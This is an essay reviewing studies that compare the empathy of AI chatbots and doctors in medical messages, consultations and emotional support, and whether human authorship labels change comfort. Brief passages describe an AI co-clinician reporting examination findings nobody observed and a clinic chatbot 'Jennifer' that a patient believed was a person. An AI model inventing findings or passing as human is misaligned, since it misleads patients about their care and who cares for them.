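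Whether the writer knew the patient matters more. Only two of the 15 studies had health professionals reply to their own patients with access to their records. In the internal medicine study, the chatbot's lead was about half the average, and in the dermatology study, it was rated much lower than the professionals. In the five pooled studies that took their questions from public forums, the SMD ranged from 0.80 to 1.91. Two studies are too few to prove much, and they differ from the forum studies in other ways. But doctors on Reddit are anonymous volunteers answering strangers, so they probably don't show their best bedside manner there.

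Four of the pooled studies used GPT-3.5 and had an average SMD of 0.51, with a confidence interval that included zero. The nine that used GPT-4 averaged 1.03, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Results varied widely even among the GPT-4 studies. Howcroft and colleagues estimated the variance of the underlying effects at 0.19, a standard deviation of about 0.44. If these effects follow a bell curve, 95% of settings would have an SMD between roughly 0.2 and 1.9. The chatbot's answer might score higher than the doctor's 55% of the time in a clinic at the low end of that range and 91% of the time in one at the high end.

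All these models are now old, so the averages are a poor guide to how current chatbots would score, though the models' age is no reason to expect current ones to score worse.

### Readers who weren't afraid

The raters in the 15 studies were clinicians, students, members of the public or people with the same disease as the person who had asked the question, and none of them scored an answer to their own question.

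Fourteen of the studies also measured empathy with unvalidated methods, usually one question with a scale from 1 to 5. The exception was the multiple sclerosis study, which used CARE. More than 1,100 people with the disease scored the chatbot 1.38 points higher than the neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest lead for any chatbot in the table. Perhaps a few warm phrases raise the score less on a ten-question measure, or perhaps people who live with a disease read answers about it differently. The study used only four patient emails, though, so a few unusually good answers from the neurologists could also explain the small lead.

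Answers to a single question about empathy can depend on small differences in wording. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, showed 275 Australians two short summaries of a consultation about an elderly woman with dementia, one written by a general practitioner and the other by GPT-4. Asked which was more empathetic or patient-centred, 61.8% chose GPT-4's. Some explained that it used people's names, or that it said the woman "has" dementia where the doctor had written that she "suffers from" it. These are reasonable preferences, but they give little evidence of which writer would be more help to a frightened family. The result also rests on a single pair of summaries.

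Raters don't always prefer the more empathetic answers. In the Chinese autism study, they found ChatGPT more empathetic than the doctors, yet 46.9% preferred the doctors' answers and 34.9% preferred ChatGPT's. Richter links this preference to the doctors' higher scores for usefulness.

### Length and wording

In the 2023 forum study, the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. Acknowledging a fear, explaining a symptom and saying what to do next all take space, so some of the chatbot's lead in empathy ratings may have come from writing four times as much.

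Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to remove this advantage. They took 200 cancer questions from the same Reddit forum and told three chatbots to keep to about 125 words, the average length of the doctors' answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, averaging 136 and 140 words, while Claude averaged 198. Six cancer doctors scored the answers without knowing who had written them. For empathy, the doctors' answers averaged 2.43 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for GPT-3.5, 3.28 for GPT-4 and 3.62 for Claude.

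Length doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-3.5 led by 0.74 points with answers only about 11 words longer. On this scale 2 meant poor, 3 acceptable and 4 good, so the two chatbots that kept to the limit scored only a little better than acceptable, and the doctors scored lower than that.

By contrast, in the breast reconstruction study, ChatGPT's full-length answers were rated more empathetic than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from the clinicians'. Its estimate is imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest lead for the brief answers.

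In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) re-examined 65 of the question-and-answer pairs from the 2023 study. Eleven trained students, who didn't know that AI had written any of the answers, scored each one for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. The largest difference was in how rushed the writer seemed, with doctors averaging 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's answers also showed more signs of careful listening, used more collaborative language and gave more encouragement to follow up. There was no difference in medical jargon.

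Reassurance was one of the features on which the chatbot and the doctors differed least, with the chatbot scoring 1.75 and the doctors 1.46. This is probably the most relevant of the 13 scores to who comforts patients better, and the chatbot's lead here is much smaller than the empathy ratings would suggest.

In one of the pairs, the chatbot's answer gave plenty of emotional reassurance, but only the doctor's dealt with what had caused the patient's panic. A 28-year-old was "freaking out" because a cardiologist was checking for a narrowing of the aorta, the body's main artery, and an article had said that life expectancy without treatment in infancy was 35. The chatbot said the anxiety was understandable, described the condition and its treatment, advised trusting the healthcare team and suggested a mental health professional. It never mentioned the figure of 35. The doctor explained that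 the figure applied to people who are *never* treated, that this patient had probably not developed the serious complications, and that nobody with the condition suddenly drops dead without warning signs. The doctor's answer was much longer than most of the doctors' answers on the forum, so it is not typical.

Ruben and colleagues also had 1,454 American adults score these answers while imagining that they were the patient. The chatbot averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors 2.60. The reported effect size of 0.56 divides this gap by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves gives about 0.83, which is still large but less than half of the 1.91 for the original study, in which clinicians did the scoring. Clinicians may judge other clinicians more harshly than the public does.

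Chatbots may also follow a formula when they express empathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 supportive replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. They identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said and validating the feeling, and found that the models kept using them in much the same sequence. The replies were to people who wanted emotional support, not medical advice. But if medical chatbots do the same, someone with a chronic illness who reads a hundred answers may stop finding much meaning in phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that", and a study in which each reader sees one or two answers would miss this.

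### Patients as raters, and some results the other way

Later studies have used more patients as raters, and chatbots have scored higher than doctors in most of them. People with cancer, for instance, have rated chatbots' answers to cancer questions as more empathetic than doctors', though patients and doctors differed in how they perceived empathy.

The hardest test of this kind compared AI with palliative care doctors, who look after people with serious illnesses and whose work depends heavily on good communication. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a news item from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), reports that people with cancer preferred the AI's empathic statements to the doctors'. This result can't be put down to the doctors being rushed volunteers on a forum.

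The reported preference needs careful interpretation because it may combine patients who knew which statement came from AI with patients who didn't. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences In Empathetic Communication By AI Vs Human Authorship* appears to describe the same trial. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, the AI and the doctor had the same writing instructions, but half of the surveys told patients which statement came from AI. CAPC also mentions positive language as a possible reason for the preference. Cheerful wording may be more pleasant to read, but it isn't obviously what someone with incurable cancer needs from a doctor.

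In a larger survey, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 1,455 people judged replies to patients' messages and also favored the AI's, but by a modest margin. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* gives the AI's lead as 0.43 points for feeling cared for and 0.30 for satisfaction. More than three-quarters of respondents were satisfied whoever had written the message. If most people are content with both, the AI's higher score may not influence many decisions about whom to consult.

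Some recent comparisons did not find AI more empathetic than clinicians. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 people at an emergency eye clinic compared discharge instructions written by a clinician with those written by GPT-5, a much newer model than those in the meta-analysis. They found the clinician's text more empathetic but were about evenly split on which text they preferred overall. The texts were in Croatian, and chatbots may be less fluent in the small phrases that convey warmth in a language with less training text. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals scored explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave high empathy scores to 43.0% of the doctors' texts, 42.1% of the AI's texts and 85.2% of the AI drafts that a doctor had revised.

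Richter's review, which reports an even larger SMD of 1.02, is not fully independent of the meta-analysis. Six of its ten studies are also in Howcroft and colleagues' review, and the 1.02 comes from only four studies. Richter is inconsistent about which four. One passage includes a study of inflammatory bowel disease in which ChatGPT scored 3.98 for empathy and specialists 3.95, while another seems to replace it with the 2023 Reddit study. The numbers fit the second version better. The other three studies have SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 in the table above, and adding the Reddit study's 1.91 gives a simple average of 1.08. Adding the bowel disease study instead, with its almost identical scores, would give about 0.6. If the second version is right, the pooled figure leaves out that null result and adds nothing to the earlier analysis.

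In Richter's German study, 64 patients scored GPT-4's answers at 4.18 for empathy and the doctors' at 2.70. The doctors who checked the answers judged a few of GPT-4's to be potentially harmful (fewer than among the human experts' answers), but the patients couldn't tell which ones.

### Whole consultations by text

Someone who writes only a single reply can't notice whether it has upset the reader. In the bowel disease study, ChatGPT matched the specialists on single questions, but raters found it less empathetic in excerpts from consultations with several exchanges.

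Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, found a similar weakness in 12 long conversations between chatbots and people acting out a medical scenario. The models were nearly always polite, but they would express sympathy for the first complaint and later list alarming diagnoses without expressing any. They also rarely asked the questions a doctor would use to steer the conversation. The sample was small, the models dated from around 2024, and there were no doctors for comparison, so the study is more useful as a source of examples than as a measurement.

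*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) had a much better design. It compared AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Patient actors played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors then answered 26 questions about the consultation, including some on empathy.

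AMIE scored significantly higher on 25 of the 26 measures. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied in relatively few consultations. Specialist doctors who read the conversations also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. An LLM therefore appears able to keep up a good manner over a whole conversation, at least if it has been trained to.

AMIE's developers had trained it for a task close to this test, using simulated consultations in which an automated critic judged its empathy and professionalism as well as its diagnoses. The doctors got two practice sessions with the chat window. Most doctors are used to talking with patients or answering the occasional message about a prescription or test result, and few would choose to take a full medical history by typing. Tu and colleagues say the format may have put the doctors at an unfair disadvantage.

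Length complicates this comparison too, because AMIE wrote considerably more than the doctors. Its creators suggest that this may have made it look as if more time had gone into each reply. The patient actors wrote about as much to the doctors as to AMIE, so there is no sign that AMIE's warmer manner got them to say more. But actors work from a script, and a real patient with something embarrassing to mention might have behaved differently.

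Real patients may also give lower empathy ratings than actors do. After a later test of AMIE in a Boston clinic, its developers concluded that patients discussing their own health rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had.

### Doctors with their voices back

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's next system, the AI co-clinician, which consults by live video. It has two LLM-based parts. The "Talker" speaks with the patient and responds to what it hears and sees, such as laboured breathing or visible distress. The "Clinical Planner" works in the background, tracks the symptoms and possible diagnoses, and sends the Talker instructions on what to ask or examine next.

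The test took place between October 2025 and February 2026. Ten doctors in training played patients in 20 scenarios, for a total of 120 consultations. Thirty of these were with one of three primary care doctors, 30 with the AI co-clinician, 30 with a version that had no Planner, and 30 with GPT-Realtime, a voice model from OpenAI. After each consultation, the person who had played the patient scored it. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

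| Measure | Doctors | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | 92.5 | 80.8 | 50.0 |
| Checking the patient's understanding | 92.5 | 64.2 | 39.2 |
| Explaining clearly | 95.8 | 83.3 | 56.7 |
| Possible diagnoses | 84.2 | 73.3 | 35.8 |
| Management plan | 90.0 | 81.7 | 40.8 |

The doctors matched or beat the AI co-clinician on every general measure. Their lead on empathy was among the largest, at 20 points, compared with about 11 for the list of possible diagnoses and 8 for the management plan. Empathy was also the only general measure on which the AI co-clinician did not significantly outperform GPT-Realtime, which suggests that its additional components improved its clinical reasoning more than its bedside manner.

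This is nearly the reverse of the text result, and it fits what defenders of human doctors would predict. Tone of voice, timing and the ability to react to a wince matter a great deal in conversation, and all of them are missing from a text chat. Patients in this study couldn't see the doctor's face, so the doctors' lead came from their voices and words alone. It might have been larger in an ordinary video call or a clinic.

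The doctors may also have scored higher partly because the actors knew when they were talking to a human doctor, although they didn't know which AI system they were talking to. People tend to rate the same words as more empathetic when they think a doctor wrote them. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, this raised ratings by about 0.25 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The scores in the video study also began as ratings from 1 to 5, and a gap of 20 points out of 100 equals 0.8 points on that scale. If knowing the source had a similar effect in both studies, it would explain less than half of the doctors' lead. However, the effect could easily be stronger for someone who has just spoken to a colleague.

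Some of these doctors may have been colleagues of the people playing patients. All three were senior doctors at the two academic centres where those people were training, and a trainee might hesitate to give a senior doctor a poor mark for empathy. The doctors also knew they were competing with AI and would be scored, so they were trying harder than the doctors most patients see. Because doctors differ so much, three can't represent the profession.

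The empathy scores were only moderately reliable. For ten scenarios, two different people played the patient with each kind of doctor or AI. Agreement between their empathy rankings was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For how well the patient's concerns were addressed, agreement was −0.06, no better than chance, so the table's row for that measure means very little.

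Still, the video study is better evidence about spoken consultations than ratings of Reddit posts are. For now, it makes it hard to argue that AI has a better bedside manner than doctors except in text. It is weaker as a forecast because voice models have had most of a year to improve since its last consultations. A sensible next test would be telephone consultations, which Howcroft and colleagues say make up 26% of British general practice appointments, and in which patients would see neither the doctor nor the AI.

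The recordings also showed that the human doctors spoke less fluently when they were less sure of a condition. The AI co-clinician stayed professional and articulate even when it left out important questions. In a case of depression it failed to check properly for self-harm, and it sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed. Empathy scores would not measure this difference in speech, and a patient who has learned to hear doubt in a doctor's voice would get no such warning from the AI.

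## Whether comfort depends on a human being behind the words

Most of the readers who found chatbots kinder than doctors didn't know which answers a chatbot had written, but a patient who opens ChatGPT knows where the answers come from. If Perry is right that sympathy comforts us by showing that we matter to someone, this knowledge should make the answers much less comforting. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who the reader believes wrote it. According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but they rate a text lower if they think it came from AI.

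### The same words under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of telling people that a human or an AI wrote a reply, in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply written by an LLM. The researchers told some of them that another participant had written it and others that an AI had.

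People who believed a human wrote the replies found them more empathic than people who believed an AI wrote them, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.34. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 60% chance that a random person told the author was human would give a higher score than a random person told it was an AI. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study as a class project at Stanford with 272 people and a newer model, and found an SMD of 0.47.

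The label also changed how people said they felt. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that people who believed a human had replied felt more comforted, validated, happy and understood, and less disturbed, angry, distressed or annoyed. The headline overstates the result, because people who knew a reply came from AI generally found it empathetic too.

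The effect depended on what kind of empathy a reply expressed. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that replies that mainly showed understanding scored almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI. Replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care scored higher when people thought a human had written them. Perry and her colleagues say AI lacks these two kinds of empathy, and participants apparently agreed. That doesn't prove AI lacks them, but someone who thinks a chatbot can't care will probably take less comfort from its caring words.

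The researchers also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, and BFHU reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people even chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. Good wording can't explain that choice, so it is perhaps the best evidence for Perry's view.

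### Weighing the label against the words

Because an LLM wrote all of these replies, the nine studies can't show whether an AI reply with an honest label comforts people more or less than a real human reply. Ruben and colleagues can say something about this, because they varied both the true author and the supposed author of medical answers from Reddit. These are the average empathy scores out of 5:

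| True author | Reader told "doctor" | Reader told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

With the same label, answers written by the chatbot scored 0.97 to 1.07 points higher than answers written by a doctor. Changing the label from "chatbot" to "doctor" raised scores by about a third as much. When the labels were correct, the chatbot scored 3.30 and the doctor 2.58. The chatbot also scored higher on trust, 3.58 to 3.12, although people trusted any answer more if they thought a doctor had written it.

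The chatbot's lead is partly due to how little empathy these doctors put into their answers. If a doctor's wording were only 0.2 points less empathic than the chatbot's, the label alone would put the doctor ahead. The label effect is also a little uncertain because the researchers removed people who failed checks such as naming the supposed author, which left 978 people who had been told "doctor" and only 476 who had been told "chatbot". If the groups started out equal in size, people told "chatbot" failed much more often, and those who remained may not have been typical.

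In other settings, the two effects roughly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people received either human or AI replies. When the replies were labeled accurately, people felt equally heard by both.

An AI label can also have very little effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In their first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for overall quality, understanding and motivation to help. Scores were slightly lower when advice was labelled as AI, but the difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

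The researchers excluded almost a third of the original participants in that experiment because they couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. In the second experiment, every page repeated the label beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time, the AI label lowered the score for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and the score for sharing the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. A label apparently has to be prominent to matter much, so small print under a chatbot's reply might hardly affect how comforting the reply is.

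Festor and colleagues' participants were also judging advice meant for someone else, whereas those in Rubin and Perry's studies read replies about their own lives. People may care more about who is speaking when they are in trouble themselves. Festor and colleagues suggest that patients in medical or palliative care might be more reluctant than these participants to accept artificial empathy.

### Labels on medical advice

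In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested whether people perceive medical advice differently depending on who they believe it came from. In two experiments, they showed 2,280 people the same four written exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told each group that the advice came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with AI.

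In the first experiment, people found advice labelled as a doctor's more empathic than advice labelled as AI's (standardised mean difference 0.27) and more reliable (0.28). They found it no easier to understand, so the AI label didn't lower every rating. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow advice labelled as AI's. Advice credited to both a doctor and AI did no better than advice credited to AI alone, although only the joint label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

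The lower reliability score matters because a patient takes little comfort from hearing that a symptom is harmless if they don't believe it. The label could therefore weaken informational as well as emotional reassurance.

The difference nearly disappeared when people could act on their opinion. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. Among those told the advice came from a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those told it came from an AI. With 410 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real gap of about five points, and saving a link takes little effort. Still, this is another case in which people's ratings of AI poorly predicted their interest in using it.

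Who gives health advice may matter less than whether it sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but whether the advice matched common sense had an effect about as large, and sometimes larger.

One of their scenarios involved a person with chest discomfort. The intuitive advice was to go to an emergency department. The counterintuitive but correct advice was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found counterintuitive advice less credible, especially in this high-risk case. Someone who fears a heart attack may therefore find good news hard to believe from anyone, so having a human deliver it would solve only part of the problem.

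Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. The human label is therefore not an advantage with everyone, and it could be a disadvantage with patients who feel that doctors have let them down.

Professionals also seem to care about the source of advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could distinguish AI advice from expert advice no better than chance, but they still rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. This belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have guessed "expert" when they liked the advice.

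### Two experiments in which people chose

In everyday life, people usually know whether they are turning to a person or a chatbot, and they often have some choice. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the psychologists Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht let people choose between the two. In three of their four studies, people imagined a series of situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and each time chose a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI".

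People chose the human 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time in the first three studies. In the fourth, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose the human 58.4% of the time, knowing they would later receive real replies to some of them. The preference was consistent but weak. In the fourth study, about a quarter of people chose AI for most of their situations, and another quarter split their choices evenly.

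Those who chose AI nevertheless rated its replies higher than human replies for empathy and for making them feel heard. The gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when five undergraduates wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 when crisis responders and other people selected for their skill wrote them. The gap was also smaller for physical suffering than for emotional suffering, which suggests some caution about applying the result to illness.

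The studies partly support Perry's argument about effort. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathic, but in all four studies people thought that AI had put in more effort. They may have answered as though the AI were a person, or judged effort from how thorough the reply looked. Either way, readers don't seem to discount a chatbot's sympathy on the grounds that it took no effort.

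Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found the opposite on choice. They asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. In three studies, 75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2% chose the chatbot.

In the second and third studies, people then had a five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, so many didn't get the kind they had chosen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and everyone knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People who had chosen AI rated the conversation much more empathic and enjoyable if they got AI than if they got a person. People who had chosen a human didn't find AI more empathic or enjoyable than a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied with AI.

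An automated check found that the chatbot was equally empathic towards both groups, so the difference probably came from how people received its words. Some people may find a chatbot's empathy comforting while others find it irritating. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one user complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another found its message kind despite knowing it was automated.

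This also makes AI's higher ratings in the card-deck experiments less impressive. Participants always received a reply from the source they had picked, so they rated AI only when they had chosen it. Shi and colleagues found that getting their choice raised people's ratings of AI but not of humans. People who have to use a chatbot because no doctor is available might therefore find it less comforting than those scores suggest.

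### Why the choices differed

Both sets of experiments used online volunteers (and, in two of Wenger and colleagues' studies, students), and in both the human was a stranger. Trust in friends or doctors therefore can't explain why most participants chose a human in one set and AI in the other.

A more likely explanation is that one study involved a single message and the other a conversation. If you ask for a written reply, you never have to interact with the person who sends it. In a live chat, a stranger reads your story as you type it and responds straight away, so you have more reason to worry about what they think of you. Shi and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their data on participants' expectations fit it. Before the conversation, participants expected a human to be more supportive than AI but also considerably more judgemental. Those who chose AI expected it to be nearly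 as supportive as a human and much less judgemental, while those who chose a human expected no difference in judgement.

How many times people choose may matter too. People who choose 20 times can try AI occasionally out of curiosity and still pick humans most of the time, whereas those who choose once have to commit to one or the other.

Familiarity does seem to matter when people can choose someone they know. In a fourth study, carried out with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, without saying that the human would be a stranger. People could choose both, and 82.1% chose a human while 25.4% chose AI. Many were presumably thinking of a friend, a partner or a therapist. AI may therefore have been popular in the other three studies more because people dislike confiding in strangers than because they like chatbots.

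### How experience changes the choice

After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers assigned partners at random, so the conversation itself must have caused most of this gap.

Most of the change in preference seems to have occurred among people who talked with a human. The numbers of people in the researchers' comparisons imply that about 68% of those assigned to AI had chosen AI beforehand, as had about 62% of those assigned to a person. After the conversations, the share choosing AI rose by about 2 percentage points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second. This comparison is rough because the second question was about a future experience and specified a stranger, and because the study had no group that skipped the conversation.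 But it suggests that contact with a person changed people's minds at least as much as contact with AI did.

Changes in their beliefs may explain this. People who talked to a human stranger found them much less judgemental than expected, though no more supportive. Those who had wanted to talk to a human found theirs less supportive than they had hoped. People who talked to AI thought it more supportive and less judgemental than they had before.

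The OpenAI study followed people for longer. For 28 days, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some to personal topics, some to non-personal ones and the rest to anything they liked. This table shows the percentages who would choose AI or a human for personal issues, before and after:

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
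|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using ChatGPT every day didn't shift the preference unless people talked to it about their lives, or were at least free to. If this carries over to medicine, patients who ask a chatbot to explain a blood test may still want a doctor for comfort, while those who tell it they are frightened may come to want one less. After a month, though, people who had discussed personal topics were still far more likely to choose a human than AI. The study measured what people said they would choose, not whom they actually talked to.

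The preference for human comfort therefore seems changeable, but it doesn't look about to disappear. A month of conversations could lower the share choosing a human by 10 points, which counts against the prediction that patients will always want a person to comfort them. The decline may not continue at that rate, though.

### A doctor is neither a stranger nor a friend

None of these experiments offered people a doctor they knew. The human was a student, a survey participant or just a label saying that a person wrote the text. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly urges caution about applying Rubin and Perry's results to clinics, because those results come from studies of emotional support. The participants had real troubles, but they weren't waiting for, say, a biopsy result.

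If a human label makes words more comforting even when the human is a stranger, it could add more comfort when the human is your doctor. *Why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026) describes Perry's more recent argument that people learn from empathy where they stand with another person, which they can't learn from an AI's words. You learn very little of this kind from the sympathy of an anonymous participant you will never deal with again, but more from that of a doctor who will treat you next month, including perhaps that they will return your call.

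But a continuing relationship could make an embarrassing problem harder to mention. A doctor will record the problem and ask about it at the next visit, whereas a patient can close an anonymous chat. An experiment could test both possibilities by offering patients a message from their own doctor or from a chatbot, and comparing an embarrassing symptom with a frightening one.

### Whether comfort that depends on a false belief is worth less

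The label experiments raise an ethical problem. In Ruben's study, messages were most comforting when an AI wrote them but they were attributed to a doctor, so a health service that cared only about how patients felt after reading a message would have a reason to deceive them about who wrote it.

One answer is that comfort is worth less, or may even wrong the patient, if it depends on a false belief that a human wrote the words, however real the relief. Mindful AI, a newsletter, compares it to a placebo. Placebos can reduce pain, but the ethical consensus is that doctors shouldn't lie to patients to produce the effect. The false belief may also lead people to act differently. One patient asked to say hello to Jennifer, a friendly clinic representative who turned out to be a chatbot. The patient had concluded from Jennifer's messages that somebody at the clinic knew her. A lonely patient who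 drew the same conclusion might rely on a person who didn't exist.

The opposing view, which follows Inzlicht and colleagues, is that comfort should be judged by how it makes people feel. If a kind message helped a frightened patient sleep, learning the next day that AI wrote it doesn't undo that. Supporters can add that people may rate AI lower than it deserves. The medical advice in Reis's experiments was identical under every label, so people who found it less reliable under the AI label were underrating good advice.

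That last point is weaker than it seems, because patients often can't check advice and have to judge it partly by its source. Trusting advice less because it comes from AI becomes less reasonable as AI becomes more accurate. But accuracy has no bearing on whether anyone cares about the patient. A patient told that a frightening statistic applies only to people who never get treatment can still take comfort from this after learning that AI wrote the message, provided it is true. But the comfort of reading "I've been thinking about you since your appointment" depends on a claim that is false when a chatbot writes it.

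Secrecy could also make real human messages less comforting. Rubin, Perry and their co-authors found that people who suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply felt less empathy and support from it. Zhao found a similar tendency in a smaller sample, but it wasn't statistically significant. If clinics often passed off AI-written sympathy as a doctor's and patients found out, they might start to doubt the messages doctors wrote themselves.

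The benefit of lying is also fairly small. In most of these experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by about a third of a standard deviation or less, and readers still found the AI's replies empathic when they knew an AI had written them. A clinic could tell patients that they are talking to a chatbot and keep most of the comfort, especially if the chatbot explains things well and doesn't claim feelings it may not have.

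## Whether warmth and reassurance improve health

Comfort is worth having even if it cures nothing, and a dying patient may want little else from a doctor. But Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather claim that human empathy has other benefits, including better medical histories, adherence to treatment and coping. If they're right, replacing a doctor with something less comforting could make patients sicker. If warmth only makes the visit more pleasant, patients lose much less by giving it up for a more accurate AI.

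### How a kind doctor could make someone healthier

Warmth and reassurance could plausibly improve health in several ways. A patient who feels at ease may disclose more, as the woman in Chida's story did, which gives the doctor a better chance of finding the right diagnosis. Patients may stick to a treatment because they trust whoever prescribed it. They may also feel less anxious or expect to get better, and expectation alone can relieve symptoms such as pain. This relief is part of the placebo effect, the benefit that comes from the context of a treatment rather than the treatment itself.

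In *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019) focus on patients' expectations. A doctor who says that a cream will stop the itching is more convincing if she seems to know her subject and understand the patient. The researchers also suggest a role for conditioning. Someone who has often recovered after seeing a doctor may start to respond to the doctor much as they would to a familiar pill, though the researchers know of no studies that test whether warmth strengthens this response.

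Human doctors don't have the advantage in all of these routes. Chatbots should help with disclosure, since some people tell them things they would hide from a doctor. But expectation depends on belief, and people in experiments by Reis and colleagues found the same medical advice less reliable when it had an AI label.

The evidence on adherence is thin. Among the studies Pincus and colleagues reviewed, one linked good explanations to better adherence, while another, which counted patients' leftover pills, found no link. In a third, patients whose doctors offered more emotional reassurance followed their treatment less well.

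### What randomised trials have found

Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, pooled 13 randomised trials of ways to improve how clinicians dealt with adult patients. They included only trials that measured health, such as blood pressure, weight or pain. They excluded trials that measured only satisfaction or adherence, and trials in which one group got more of the clinician's time.

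The pooled standardised mean difference (SMD) was 0.11 in favour of the better relationship. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random patient from the better-relationship group would do better than a random patient from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The p-value of 0.02 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.20, so the effect is probably real but could be negligible.

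Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years has an SMD of only 0.06. This comparison makes the doctors' effect look more important than it is. Suppose a drug halves the share of people who have a heart attack, from 2% to 1%. The SMD is the difference of 0.01 divided by a standard deviation of about 0.12, or 0.08, which is small because most people would never have had a heart attack. A small SMD can therefore represent a large benefit when the outcome is rare and serious, but usually not when nearly everyone in the trial has the problem, as with pain. On a 10-point pain scale with a standard deviation of 2, an SMD of 0.11 is about a fifth of a point.

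Even this small effect may not be due to warmth. Eight of the 13 trials gave the intervention group something extra, such as leaflets, coaching for patients or monthly performance reports for doctors. Two trials used a comparison group whose care was probably worse than usual, because the researchers told clinicians to be less empathic and say as little as possible, or to act in a controlling way. On the other hand, many of the trials tested training courses, which may barely change how a doctor behaves, so they could have found almost no effect even if warmth worked well.

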